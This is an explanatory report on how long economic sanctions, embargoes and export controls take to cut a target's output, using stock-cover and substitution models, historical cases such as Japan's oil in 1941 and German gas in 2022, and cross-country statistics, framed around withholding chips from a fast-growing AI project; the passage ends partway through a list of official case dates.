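# How long sanctions and embargoes take to have real economic effect, and what this implies for cutting off an AI project's supplies

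## What it means for a sanction to take effect

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade or finance that governments place on a country, firm or person for political ends. Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, traces them back to 432 BCE, when Athens restricted trade with the city of Megara. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, put the number of programmes in force in 2023 at about 600, up from about 200 ten years earlier. The government or coalition that imposes a sanction is called the sender, and the country, firm or project it sanctions is called the target.

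A sanction rarely harms its target on the day it is announced. Officials first have to write the rule, ships already at sea still unload, the target draws on its stocks, and its buyers look for other sellers. The delay can range from hours to years, depending on the case and on what one measures.

The delay matters because outsiders might try to restrain a leading AI project, perhaps one that could otherwise outgrow the rest of the world, by withholding its chips or other supplies. That can work only if the shortage begins while the project still needs those supplies. A two-year delay is tolerable when the target is an economy growing by a few percent a year, but a project whose abilities double every four months would double them six times in that period, a 64-fold increase.

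### The instruments

An embargo is a legal ban on trade with a target, in all goods or in some. The US embargo on Cuba, which President Kennedy proclaimed in February 1962, is still in place (Krulikowski 2024, *Economic Sanctions*). Complete trade bans like this are now very rare. Felbermayr and colleagues find them between fewer than one in a thousand pairs of countries since 2003, and about four in five sanction regimes in 2023 didn't restrict trade at all, using only measures such as travel bans and financial penalties. The general record on sanctions therefore mostly covers measures other than cutting off supplies.

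An export control forbids the sale of listed goods or technology to a target without a licence. Writers on sanctions often leave out general export controls because they are not punitive, according to PBS's *What are economic sanctions*. But these controls matter most for cutting off an AI project's supplies, since governments use them on advanced chips. They also tend to be open-ended. Iacoviello sees little expectation that the limits on China's access to chip-making technology will end, whatever China does. A target in that position has good reason to build its own supply.

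A reserve freeze blocks a central bank's access to the money and securities it holds abroad. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, stresses that an asset freeze suspends the owner's rights without transferring ownership, so the bank still owns the money but cannot spend it.

A blockade uses naval or other force to physically stop goods from reaching or leaving a target. The ICRC, the Red Cross body concerned with the laws of war, holds that other countries must respect a blockade only if the blockading side keeps enough force in place to prevent all access. That side must also declare the blockade, stating when it starts and how long neutral ships have to leave.

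Secondary sanctions are penalties on firms in third countries for dealing with the target. A sender uses them to close the gaps in a sanction it already has.

### Damage and political success

Felbermayr and colleagues observe that economists usually call a sanction effective when it does significant economic damage, while political scientists ask whether the target did what the sender wanted. Only the economic sense matters here, although most of the literature is about the political one. Sanctions have a poor record by the political standard. Iacoviello cites a well-known count in which about a third of the cases between 1914 and 2006 reached their stated goals, and some critics of that count think the true share is a good deal lower.

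These rates also have a selection problem. FREE Policy Briefs' *The Effects of Sanctions* (2022) points out that sanctions are imposed only after the threat of them has failed, so the sample leaves out the easy successes, where the threat alone was enough. When Felbermayr and colleagues include threats, they find that targets change their policies in over half of the cases.

We can't infer much about speed from any of this. A target can lose most of its imports in a month and hold out for decades, or it can give in to a threat before it has lost anything. The length of a sanction is no better a guide. Senders kept sanctions in place for about five and a half years on average (Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues, 2026, *From imposition to lifting*), but the damage may have come in the first month or never. For a supply cutoff, the economic reading is the right one, because it hardly matters whether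 an AI project's managers have changed their minds if the project cannot get chips.

According to the FREE brief, researchers most often measure economic effect by a country's total output (its GDP), because that one number summarises so much. GDP is too broad a measure for a cutoff aimed at a single industry, which could shut down completely while GDP barely changed. A better measure is the activity the sender wants to reduce, whether that is oil income, tank production or the training of AI models.

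Measuring a sanction's effect also requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the sanction, which nobody observes. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the rouble came under severe pressure and depositors ran on the banks. Itskhoki and Ribakova (2024), in *The Economics of Sanctions*, consider it nearly impossible to separate the direct effect of the sanctions from the effect of panic about the war.

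### From the event to the shortage

Eight dates describe the course of a supply cutoff: when the event that prompts it occurs, when those imposing it agree to act, when they announce it, when it takes legal force, when deliveries fall, when stocks run out, when output falls, and when leakage brings a recovery. The intervals between these dates have different causes, and those imposing the cutoff can shorten only some of them.

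Agreement time is how long a coalition takes to agree on a measure after the event that prompts it. It can be long where every member has a veto, as in the European Union. Itskhoki and Ribakova blame much of the slowness in sanctioning Russian energy on the cost to the countries imposing the sanctions. European governments feared losing the fuel, and the US government feared a jump in world oil prices.

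Legal delay is the time from the announcement to the day the measure applies in full, including any wind-down period for existing contracts. For example, the EU adopted its ban on seaborne Russian crude in June 2022, but the ban took effect on 5 December. The ban on refined products took effect two months after that.

The delivery delay comes next, and runs from the day a measure applies to the day deliveries fall. Goods already on their way often get through. The US export rules on Russia and Belarus had savings clauses that allowed this, according to BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. A shipment could go ahead if the exporter had an actual order and the goods were aboard a carrier, bound for the port, by midnight on the cut-off date. Goods in a warehouse with no identified customer needed a licence. The delay can also be negative. Many companies cut back their business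 in Russia or left in 2022 before any rule forced them to, which Itskhoki and Ribakova call self-sanctioning.

Stock cover is how long the target can keep up its normal use from stocks and remaining supply after deliveries fall. When it ends, output falls. The time to bind is the whole stretch from the announcement to a measurable fall in the activity the sender wants to reduce. In the simple case:

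time to bind = legal delay + delivery delay + stock cover

This sum leaves out the time taken to agree on the sanction because it counts from the announcement. Any estimate of how soon after a crisis a shortage could arrive has to include that time too.

The same sequence applies to a target that depends on exports, except that its stock is the goods it has already moved beyond the sender's reach, and its income is what eventually falls. The United States reimposed a naval blockade on Iran on 14 July 2026. MarineLink's *Iran Reaches Seven Weeks Without Crude Exports Due to US Hormuz Blockade* (2026) reports that no Iranian crude passed through the Strait of Hormuz to China in the next seven weeks, yet traders were still offering cargoes for September and October from tankers already in Asia. ynet Global's *Iran’s offshore oil stockpile could run out by October* (2026) reports that the offshore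 stock had dropped from about 90 million barrels to 29 million by 8 September and could run out by October. Fresh deliveries stopped almost at once, but sales could continue for perhaps three months after the blockade began.

Leakage is supply that still reaches the target, through exemptions, non-participating countries, rerouted trade or smuggling. Evasion is leakage that breaks or deliberately gets round the rules. Leakage usually grows, since middlemen need time to set up. Turkey does not produce chips, but Itskhoki and Ribakova list it among the key exporters of chips to Russia in 2022 and 2023.

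### One case, several answers

A hypothetical country makes glass for military optics. Its factories use 100 tonnes of imported soda ash a month, and its warehouses hold 1,200 tonnes, a year's normal use. On 1 January it seizes a neighbour's port. A coalition of its suppliers agrees on an embargo and announces it on 1 March, and the ban applies from 1 June. Cargoes already at sea keep arriving until 1 July. After that, imports run at 40 tonnes a month, all from countries outside the coalition.

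The factories now draw 60 tonnes a month from the warehouses, so the stock lasts 1,200 ÷ 60 = 20 months. Then glass output drops to 40% of normal. Six months later new middlemen have raised imports to 80 tonnes a month, and output recovers to 80%.

| Step | Date | Interval that ends here |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting event | 1 January, year 1 | |
| Agreement | 1 March, year 1 | Agreement time: 2 months |
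| Announcement | 1 March, year 1 | |
| Legal force | 1 June, year 1 | Legal delay: 3 months |
| Fall in deliveries | 1 July, year 1 | Delivery delay: 1 month |
| Exhaustion of stocks | 1 March, year 3 | Stock cover: 20 months |
| Fall in output | 1 March, year 3 | Time to bind: 24 months |
| Recovery through leakage | 1 September, year 3 | |

Observers can give different answers about whether and when the same embargo worked. Suppose shares in the glassmakers lose a third of their value in the first week of March, year 1. A reporter can truthfully write that the sanction worked in a week. A customs official will date its effect to July, four months after the announcement, and a factory manager will say it took two years. If the country never gives back the port, a political scientist will call the embargo a failure.

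The intervals also affect one another. Suppose the target doubles its orders during the three months before the ban applies and stockpiles an extra 300 tonnes, enough to cover the 60-tonne monthly gap for another five months. The wind-down period has then delayed the ban's effect by eight months instead of three. Something like this happened to Russia on a larger scale. Itskhoki and Ribakova argue that the sanctions of 2014 and the years of debate about what might follow gave Russia warning, and that it used the time to build up reserves and a domestic payments system. Iacoviello makes the same criticism of gradual sanctions in general, going back to those on Italy in 1935.

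### What each kind of record can date

Financial prices are available daily or more often and can date a market's reaction to within hours. But they reflect what traders expect, and traders may be wrong or may be reacting to the war rather than the sanctions. The direction of a price change can also mislead. Iacoviello cites a theoretical result that sanctions weaken a target's currency if they limit its exports or freeze its assets, but strengthen it if they limit its imports. A supply cutoff could therefore be working even as the target's currency rises.

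Ship-tracking data are nearly as fast, and they measure the movement of goods instead of expectations. gCaptain's *Iran’s Main Oil Terminals Remain Empty as US Blockade Bites* (2026) reported on 19 October that Iran's main loading terminals had stood empty for weeks. Such data are good for dating the fall in deliveries, but they can't show when the money runs out.

Customs figures usually come monthly and company accounts quarterly. Studies that compare many countries often use yearly figures for the output of a whole economy, which can hide large changes within the year. In the invented case, glass output averages 63% of normal in year 3, and that average shows neither the six months at 40% nor the month in which the fall began.

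The effect of sanctions on Russia in 2022 looks different depending on the data used. Daily data show a crisis of about two months. Itskhoki and Ribakova report that the central bank more than doubled its interest rate to 20% on 28 February and that markets were calming down by April. Trade data show a slump of more than half a year, with imports falling steeply and beginning to recover only in the autumn. Yearly data show a shallow dip, with GDP shrinking by 1.2% in 2022 and growing by 3.6% in 2023, according to official Russian figures that Itskhoki and Ribakova treat with caution.

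Much of the cross-country research uses the coarsest of these scales. Kwon and colleagues estimate that complete trade sanctions eliminate about 58% of trade between sender and target. But their data are yearly, and by trade recovering "instantaneously" after a sanction ends, they mean within a year. They count the calendar year in which a sanction began as its first year, so if it began in November, ten of those twelve months came before it. With yearly data, researchers cannot distinguish a shortage that arrives in three weeks from one that arrives in ten months.

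## Economic models: how stocks and substitutes delay a shortage

How long output holds up after deliveries fall depends mostly on what the target has in stock and what it can use instead. The calculation differs between consumable inputs, which production uses up (oil, gas, soda ash), and durable inputs, which keep working for years (machines, aircraft, chips).

### Stock cover for a consumable input

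Let S be the stock on the day deliveries fall, d the amount the target normally uses each month, and r the amount it still receives. The warehouses lose d − r each month, so they are empty after T months, where

T = S / (d − r)

For the glassmaking country this was 1,200 ÷ (100 − 40) = 20 months.

Rationing lowers d and leakage raises r. Both narrow the monthly gap, and a modest change can make the stock last much longer. If the glassmakers cut their use of soda ash by 20%, the gap shrinks from 60 tonnes to 40 and the stock lasts 30 months. If they cut it by 40%, the stock lasts five years. Rationing stops some production early, but the target chooses which production to stop. A government that closes its window-glass factories first can keep military optics in production long after the sender expected it to end.

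Growing leakage can prevent the shortage altogether. Suppose the gap starts at G tonnes a month and middlemen narrow it by k tonnes every month. It closes after G/k months, by which time stocks have fallen by G²/(2k) tonnes. With G = 60 and k = 2, the loss is 900 tonnes, so a country with 1,200 tonnes in store never runs out. With k = 1, it would need 1,800 tonnes, so its 1,200 tonnes run out after about 25 months.

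### Japan's oil in 1941

On 25 July 1941 the US government froze Japanese assets in the United States because Japan was moving troops into southern Indochina. It also prohibited oil exports to Japan, according to *Data commentary* from JACAR, Japan's online archive of historical records. This was a severe cut because Japan had been buying 80% of its oil from the United States in the late 1930s, according to *Financial History* magazine (2020).

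A month earlier the American naval attaché in Tokyo had collected estimates of Japan's stocks. They ran from 6.0 to 10.8 million tons, as warshipsresearch's *Japanese naval oil storage on 27 June 1941* (2024) relates, and he thought the higher figure more nearly right. One of his sources put yearly use at about 5 million tons of crude oil and 0.94 million tons of gasoline. Domestic wells gave about 2.7 million barrels a year, or 0.37 million tons, according to the web history *World War II -- Japan strategic concepts oil petroleum*. If Japan could import nothing at all, its stock cover was between

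6.0 ÷ (5.94 − 0.37) = 1.08 years, or 13 months

and

10.8 ÷ (5.94 − 0.37) = 1.94 years, or 23 months.

The reserve was in fact about 43 million barrels, roughly 6 million tons, so the attaché had accepted the wrong estimate. His figure for consumption may also have been wrong. According to the same web history, the stock would last two years in normal times but one year at war, which implies much lower peacetime use than his source reported. A sender planning around this embargo could easily have misjudged the date of the shortage by a year.

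Japan went to war before that date. On 12 September, seven weeks after the freeze, the war minister told students to economise on fuel. The *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946) of the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, the official American inquiry into the bombing of Japan, dates the effective commitment to war to mid-October and describes the navy as gravely concerned about its shrinking oil supply. The Survey had access to the surviving Japanese records. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, 135 days after the freeze. By then, at the rate of use above, it had consumed about 2 million tons of its stock, a third of the total.

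The formula helps explain the timing. A navy needs oil to fight, so if Japan's leaders were going to war, they had to start while they still had enough for a campaign. If the stock would last 24 months in peacetime or 12 months at war, and they wanted six months of war fuel in hand, they had to start within a year. They also planned to raise r by seizing the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. They had reasons besides oil, and the United States Strategic Bombing Survey lists several, including Germany's victories over the Soviet Union and the weakness of Allied forces in the Pacific. Still, the embargo's largest consequence, the war, came while Japan had most of its stored oil left.

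### Equipment that keeps working

When a sender cuts off machines, the ones already installed go on running. The target loses the machines it would have added and those it can't replace as they wear out. Suppose its stock of machines would have grown at a rate g per year, and that machines wear out at a rate w. Without the cutoff, K machines become K·e^(gt) after t years. With a complete cutoff they shrink to K·e^(−wt). Dividing the second by the first gives the target's stock as a fraction of what it would have been:

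fraction = e^(−(g + w)t)

This falls to one half after ln 2 / (g + w) years, where ln 2 is about 0.69.

After seven years without new machine tools, a country has half the stock it would otherwise have had, if that stock would have grown by 3% a year and wears out at 7% a year. A stock that would have doubled every year (g = 0.69) and wears out at 10% a year reaches the halfway point in under 11 months. A fast-growing chip fleet would be closer to this second case.

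At that moment, the owner of the fast-growing stock still has 92% of the machines it started with. It is far behind its plans but has lost very little of its existing capacity. A sender that wants to stop the target's current activity has to wait for the machines to wear out, and at 10% a year the stock takes about seven years to halve. So cutting off durable goods can slow a target's growth quickly but shut it down only very slowly.

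Leakage matters even more here than it does for consumables. If a share L of the machines the target would have bought still gets through, the fraction becomes L + (1 − L)e^(−(g + w)t), which never drops below L. The target takes nearly 60% longer to fall to half of what it would have had if a quarter of purchases leak through, and never falls that far if half do. A ban that includes spare parts also raises the wear rate w, though owners can lower it again by stripping some machines to repair the rest.

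### Substitutes

Neither formula allows for the target doing without the missing input. Economists measure how easily it can do so with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. At σ = 0, production needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so a car plant without steering columns makes no cars, however many engines it has. At σ = 1, substitution is easy, and losing some of a cheap input barely reduces output.

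Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, apply a standard formula to German gas. If gas makes up a share α of the economy's costs, and its supply falls to a fraction q of normal while other inputs stay the same, then output as a fraction of normal is

Y = [α·q^((σ−1)/σ) + 1 − α]^(σ/(σ−1))

Elasticities rise with time. A glassmaker can't convert a furnace from gas to fuel oil overnight, but given some months it may be able to, and Moll and colleagues report a German case where this happened. Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022), in *What if?*, cite a survey of published estimates in which the average price elasticity for natural gas is 0.18 within a year and 0.68 over longer periods. In this simple model that number is the same as σ. With α at 1%, roughly the German figure for gas, the formula gives these losses of output:

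| Elasticity σ | Gas cut by 20% | Gas cut by 50% | Gas cut by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 36% | 87% |
| 0.18 (gas, within a year) | 0.4% | 4.4% | 73% |
| 0.68 (gas, longer run) | 0.2% | 0.8% | 4% |
| 1 (easy substitution) | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2.3% |

Moll and colleagues stress that even a tiny ability to substitute removes most of the damage, reducing the loss in the first column from 20% to 2.7%. This is true when a fifth of the input is cut off, but when nine-tenths is cut off, the same ability prevents almost none of the damage, and the difference between the short run and the long run becomes enormous. A sender that can block only a fifth of an input should therefore expect little effect, while one that can block nearly all of it may do great damage if the target has no time to adapt. The loss also grows with the input's share of costs,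 α. Doubling α from 1% to 2% raises the 2.7% loss to 4.5%.

An economy also substitutes more easily than any one factory. Each plant may need its inputs in rigid proportions, but customers can switch to other products, and firms can import the product instead of the input. When gas became expensive in 2022, the chemical company BASF cut ammonia production at its main German site, made more in its plants abroad and bought ammonia from other countries. Moll and colleagues think this explains why so many industrialists, who were right about their own production lines, expected disaster, though the paper also mentions lobbying as a reason. For sanctions on a single firm or industry, the engineers' view that inputs are needed in rigid proportions may well be the better guide, provided the target can't buy the finished product elsewhere.

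### A forecast and its outcome: German gas in 2022

On 7 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Bachmann and colleagues estimated what losing Russian energy would cost Germany. Russia had supplied 55% of Germany's gas. They assumed that new imports would replace 5 percentage points of this and that power stations could free about 20 more by burning coal, leaving other users with 30% less gas. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.1, lower than most published estimates, GDP would fall by 2.2%. A more detailed model, with trade between 30 industries in 40 countries, gave a fall of only 0.2 to 0.3%. They published a range of 0.5 to 3%, rounding up the top end to allow for effects outside the model.

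Industry and government rejected this. BASF's chief executive warned of the worst crisis since the Second World War, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that didn't really work. Studies paid for by unions and business associations predicted losses of 6 to 12% of GDP. One academic paper, *Economic consequences of a sudden stop of energy imports*, forecast a loss of 3.2 to 8% in its main scenario, or 1.2 to 3% if Germany could easily replace the Russian gas. In either case, weaker demand would add another 2 to 4%.

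Germany kept buying Russian gas, but Russia cut the supply. It reduced flows through the Nord Stream 1 pipeline to 40% in June 2022, then to about 20%, and stopped them on 31 August. German GDP still grew by nearly 2% in 2022. It shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter of that year, then stayed roughly flat through the first three quarters of 2023. Output in energy-intensive industries, such as chemicals and paper, fell by close to 20%, but the rest of industry declined only slightly. The feared chain reaction, in which a glass shortage would leave medicines without bottles and hospitals without medicines, did not happen.

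These figures rule out a loss of 12%, but they can't confirm a loss of 2%, because nobody knows how fast Germany would have grown with the gas. Moll and Schularick were also assessing a forecast they had helped to write. Tarek Hassan, the economist who discussed their paper at the Brookings Institution, agreed that the forecast had proved right. But in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* (2023), he added that such models assume governments leave price signals and incentives in place. Germany did this by paying households a lump sum based on their past gas use, so they still saved the full market price on every unit they didn't burn. A price cap would have weakened that incentive.

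The forecast was also right partly because its errors cancelled out. Extra imports from other countries came to about 33% of Germany's earlier gas use, compared with 5% in the forecast. Power stations saved almost no gas, because French nuclear plants were failing and a drought had reduced hydropower. German gas use fell by about 20% between July 2022 and March 2023, with industry down 26% and households down 17%. The economy therefore faced a milder cut than the one in the model. Moll and colleagues attribute less than 13% of the savings in 2022 to mild temperatures.

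The five months of warning mattered less than many people thought. They argued that Germany got through the winter only because it kept filling its storage with Russian gas until August. Moll and colleagues tested this by subtracting that gas from what was left at the end of the winter. Germany received about 100 terawatt-hours of Russian gas between April and August, equal to 40% of its storage capacity, and its storage was still 65% full when the winter ended. A cutoff on 1 April would have left it 25% full, even if nobody had saved any more gas in response. The timing of the cutoff is a large part of the reason. Germans use about three times as much gas in winter as in summer, so d in the stock formula changes through the year, and the same storage lasts far longer from April than from November. The calculation assumes that imports from elsewhere would have stayed at their actual level,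 though they would have cost more in the spring.

### The numbers the models need

The elasticity in these models has to come from outside them. Bachmann and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to estimate, especially for large changes in what an economy uses. Most published estimates come from ordinary price movements, when buyers adjust only a little, whereas a cutoff forces a much larger adjustment. Estimates also vary a great deal between inputs. The survey that gives 0.18 for natural gas within a year gives 0.02 for heating oil. For a 50% cut, an elasticity of 0.18 implies a mild recession and 0.02 implies a collapse. There may be no estimate at all for an input that no one has ever withheld.

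One partial way round this is to watch prices. If the target can't substitute, the price of the missing input soars and takes up a much larger share of spending. Bachmann and colleagues derive an approximation that uses this share in place of the elasticity:

loss ≈ (old share + half the rise in the share) × size of the cut, in logarithms

Gas's old share of national spending was about 1.2%. If it quadrupled to 4.8% after a 30% cut, the loss would be (1.2% + 1.8%) × 0.36, or about 1%. The share did roughly quadruple in 2022. This calculation is a useful check on forecasts of collapse, because they imply an absurdly high price for the input. But the sender sees the price only after the cutoff has begun, and may never see it if the target buys on the black market.

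The German model also left out how a shock spreads through demand, as people who pay more for heating buy less of everything else and other firms then lay off workers. Moll and colleagues now consider this omission the biggest gap in their forecast. The model compared a year with gas to a year without, so it could estimate the size of the loss but not when it would arrive. Bernstein, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Insecurity*, object that trade models of this kind depend on assumptions nobody has measured well, and they use the historical record of sanctions instead.

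## Cross-country statistics on how fast output falls

Most recent statistical work on sanctions uses the Global Sanctions Data Base (2025), which lists 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. For each case it gives the sender, the target, the type of sanction, the stated aim and the years it began and ended. As Felbermayr and colleagues point out, it has no detail on products or sectors, so a researcher can see that a sender restricted part of its trade with a target in 1983, but not whether the restrictions covered sugar or machine parts. It also leaves out unofficial boycotts, which China often uses.

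### Studies that count sanctions

Neuenkirch and Neumeier (2014), in *The Impact of UN and US Economic Sanctions on GDP Growth*, compared growth in years with and without sanctions for 68 countries that the UN or the United States sanctioned between 1976 and 2012. UN sanctions lowered growth in GDP per head by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points a year, and the effect lasted ten years. US sanctions lowered it by 0.5 to 0.9 points a year, and the effect lasted seven. For the journal version (2015), they widened the sample to 160 countries, 67 of them sanctioned, and estimated that UN sanctions lowered growth by more than 2 points a year, a cumulative loss of 25.5% of GDP per head.

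The working paper also estimates that UN sanctions take 4.88 percentage points off growth at first, and 0.32 points less with each year that passes. Because this estimate assumes a straight line, it can't show little effect in the first year followed by a slump in the second. Neuenkirch and Neumeier also tried a curve, but dropped it because the results were implausible.

The estimated effect may also be too large. Even the mildest UN sanctions, mainly arms embargoes and travel bans, appear to reduce growth by 1.7 percentage points a year, and a travel ban seems unlikely to do that. The estimate probably includes some of the damage from the wars that led the UN to act, although the model controls for armed conflict. As a check, Neuenkirch and Neumeier looked at 13 countries that avoided UN sanctions because of a veto, and found no fall in growth. But the 13 include China, France and the United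 Kingdom, which are not very comparable to a country in civil war.

*The Economic Effects of International Sanctions* (Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier, 2021) estimates the effect separately for each year instead of fitting a straight line. Its event study uses data on 158 countries from 1960 to 2016 and covers the three years before a sanction, the first ten years under it and the three years after it ends. It compares sanctioned countries with those that were threatened but not sanctioned, since these probably had similar troubles. Growth was 1.32 percentage points lower in the first year of sanctions and 1.50 points lower in the second, which left GDP per head about 2.8% lower. The targets had not made up the loss three years after the sanctions ended.

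Foreign direct investment was already down by 37% in the first year, while total trade fell clearly only in the second. Investors may react before most goods stop moving. The study provides little evidence about the longest sanctions. Eleven countries, including Cuba and Iraq, were under sanctions in every year with complete data, so they add nothing to the estimate because there is no earlier period to compare with.

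In *Do Sanctions Affect Growth?*, Kwon, Syropoulos and Yotov (2022) tried to separate the effect of sanctions from the effect of whatever provoked them. They used an instrumental variable, which is something that makes sanctions more likely but doesn't otherwise affect the target's economy. Their instrument is the number of sanctions each sender imposes in a given year. The United States, for example, imposed an average of 2.8 new sanctions a year before Congress passed a broad emergency-powers law in 1977 and 6.7 a year afterwards, an increase that no single target's economy caused.

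With this method, each additional sanction lowers GDP per head by 0.39% in the same year, compared with 0.14% in an ordinary regression. The margin of error for the 0.39% runs from almost zero to about 0.8%. Each sanctioning country counts as a separate sanction, so a single UN measure can add well over a hundred. The 0.39% is therefore best read as the effect of one more country imposing sanctions.

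Kwon and colleagues found no statistically significant effect over periods of eight and twelve years, but they advise caution about this result. Their model holds the target's stock of buildings and machines constant, so it leaves out any damage sanctions do by stopping the country from buying machines. For a cutoff of durable goods, that would be the main source of harm.

### Measuring how much trade a sanction covers

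A yes-or-no measure gives an arms embargo the same weight as a ban on all trade. Bernstein and colleagues replaced it with a measure of intensity. They identified 535 sanction policies since 1870 and calculated for each target and year:

intensity = trade that falls under sanction ÷ GDP

The trade and GDP figures both come from the year before the sanctions. If a country's imports from a neighbour are worth 4% of its GDP, and the neighbour bans fuel exports, which make up half of that trade, the intensity is 2%. When several countries impose sanctions, their intensities are added together.

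Most sanctions are small. The median new one covers trade worth half a percent of GDP, while the largest in the data covers 86.5%. Bernstein and colleagues searched old laws, resolutions and newspapers to find out which goods each partial sanction covered. They could not identify the goods for 83% of partial sanctions, so they assumed that a quarter of the trade was affected. Assuming three quarters instead did not change the results.

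The researchers excluded every case in which the target fought a war within the next five years, which left 69 of 227 sanction periods. They compared countries whose sanctions had just begun or changed with countries on a similar growth path whose sanctions had not changed. For each 1% of GDP in sanctioned trade, the target lost about 0.3 percentage points of GDP over five years, and unemployment rose by about 0.1 percentage points. Sanctions would have to block trade worth about 10% of the target's GDP, a third of all trade for a typical rich country, to reduce its GDP by 2 to 3%.

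Complete sanctions reduce trade between sender and target to about 3% of its former value on average. But an economy can lose nearly all its trade with one partner and hardly shrink, presumably because it finds other partners or does without.

How much a sanctioned country loses depends on how heavily it relies on a few trading partners. Bernstein and colleagues measure this concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares of all trading partners. A country that buys equally from four others scores 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and one that buys 90% from one supplier and 10% from another scores 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Countries below about 0.25 seem to escape harm. For countries whose concentration is one standard deviation above the average, the loss rises from 0.3 to almost 2 points for each 1% of GDP under sanction. That estimate is imprecise, but its direction agrees with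 the substitution models, in which a target suffers most when it can't replace what it has lost.

Countries that depend on exporting primary commodities also do worse than others, losing about 1 point for each 1% of GDP under sanction, while those that depend on importing them do not. The finding on imports is weak evidence about the loss of a critical input, because primary commodities here range from food to fuels and chemicals, and many of them have sellers all over the world.

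The 0.3 figure may also be too low for large sanctions. In a simpler comparison in the same paper, countries under above-median sanctions fell about 5 points behind their earlier trend within four years. The typical sanction in that group covered 3.2% of GDP, so a rate of 0.3 points per 1% implies a loss of only about 1 point. Part of the gap may arise because the simpler comparison has no control group. Another possible reason is that the main model assumes each additional percent does the same damage, whereas in the substitution formula the last units cut off do far more damage than the first.

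### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Measure of a sanction | Targets at war | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuenkirch and Neumeier | In force or not | Included | Over 2 points of growth a year for ten years (UN sanctions) |
| Gutmann and colleagues | In force or not, by year | Included | 2.8% of GDP per head within two years |
| Kwon and colleagues (2022) | Number of sanctions | Included | 0.39% of GDP per head in the same year, for each additional sanction |
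| Bernstein and colleagues | Trade affected, as a share of GDP | Excluded | 0.3 points over five years, for each 1% of GDP under sanction |

Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies measure sanctions. When Bernstein and colleagues went back to a yes-or-no measure, they found a loss of about 5 points over five years, roughly in line with Gutmann and colleagues. They then removed the most intense tenth of sanctions, and the loss became smaller and statistically insignificant. So the average in the yes-or-no studies seems to come from a few very severe cases and is a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary sanction.

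Wars also inflate the estimates. When Bernstein and colleagues added the war cases back, their estimated losses grew. Libya is an extreme example. Its GDP fell by more than half in 2011, when it faced both a civil war and UN, EU and US sanctions, and a simple regression would attribute some of the war's damage to the sanctions.

The bias can also make sanctions look less harmful than they are. Kwon and colleagues cite Singapore, which Indonesia sanctioned in the 1960s as part of its dispute with Malaysia. Singapore became independent in 1965 and grew fast, so a simple regression makes the sanction appear to have raised its GDP by 47%. They think this error is larger on average than the opposite one, since correcting for it more than doubled their estimate. Bernstein and colleagues suspect that wars still distort the corrected figure.

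Another problem is that a target that expects a sanction may act early, so the year before the sanction is no longer a normal year to compare with. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions* (Djankov and Su, 2024) describes research by Sylvanus Afesorgbor in which threats of sanctions increased trade, as traders stockpiled goods while they still could. Other traders may instead move their business away from the likely sender. Bernstein and colleagues tested for early action by measuring trade two years before the sanction instead of one. In the version of their model used for this test, the loss per 1% of GDP rose from 0.4–0.5 points to 0.6–0.8. This is consistent with preparation reducing the loss, but the difference is within the margin of error.

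### Two weeks or eight months

All four studies use yearly data, which again don't show timing within a year. Suppose one embargo starts on 1 January and another on 18 August, and in both cases output drops by 3% on 1 September. Output is then 3% lower for four months of the first year, an average loss of 1%, and 3% lower throughout the second. The yearly figures are identical, even though output took eight months to fall in the first case and two weeks in the second, a delay about 17 times as long.

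The estimates of Gutmann and colleagues are ambiguous in the same way. The loss they find is split almost evenly between the first and second calendar years. This would happen if sanctions began at random times of year and output dropped at once. It would also happen if most sanctions began in January and output dropped six months later, or if a coup in the first year led to the sanctions and caused the early loss itself.

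The Reagan administration wanted to force Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government from power. In 1983 it cut the country's sugar quota by 90%, and in 1985 it banned all trade. Bernstein and colleagues give total trade between the two countries as $178.7 million in 1984, $91 million in 1985 and $6.1 million in 1986, about 3% of the 1984 level. By these figures, even a complete embargo by a much larger country took until its second year to end nearly all trade.

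The delay may have been much shorter than that suggests. The embargo took effect in early May 1985. At the previous year's pace, the two countries would have traded about $62 million by then. That leaves $29 million for the rest of the year, or two months' worth. The yearly totals fit either trade that continued normally for two months and then stopped, or trade that dwindled until December.

Yearly data can obscure how much warning a country had, as well as how long sanctions took to have an effect. Gutmann and colleagues count a threat only if no sanction followed in the same calendar year, and by that rule a threat preceded 39 of their 128 sanction episodes. A threat in March followed by an embargo in October would not count, although seven months is long enough to stockpile supplies. Gutmann and colleagues find no sign of a downturn in the years before sanctions, but they cite a study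 of shorter periods by Matthieu Crozet and Julian Hinz, which found a significant fall in trade in the three months before sanctions began.

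## Official records: how long coalitions take to put a sanction in force

Legal texts date the early steps of a sanction far more precisely than yearly statistics do. A resolution, regulation or licence gives its adoption date and usually the date it takes effect, so agreement time and legal delay can be counted to the day. These texts don't record deliveries, stocks or output.

In the counts below, agreement time ends when the sender formally adopts the measure or fixes its starting date. Legal delay ends when the main ban applies, even if some exemptions last longer.

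### Five cases

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Four days later the UN Security Council's *Resolution 661* (1990) banned nearly all trade with Iraq and occupied Kuwait. The ban applied from that day and overrode existing contracts. It exempted goods that had left Iraq or Kuwait by 6 August, so states could still import oil from a tanker that had sailed on the 5th, but it made no such exception for supplies bound for Iraq.

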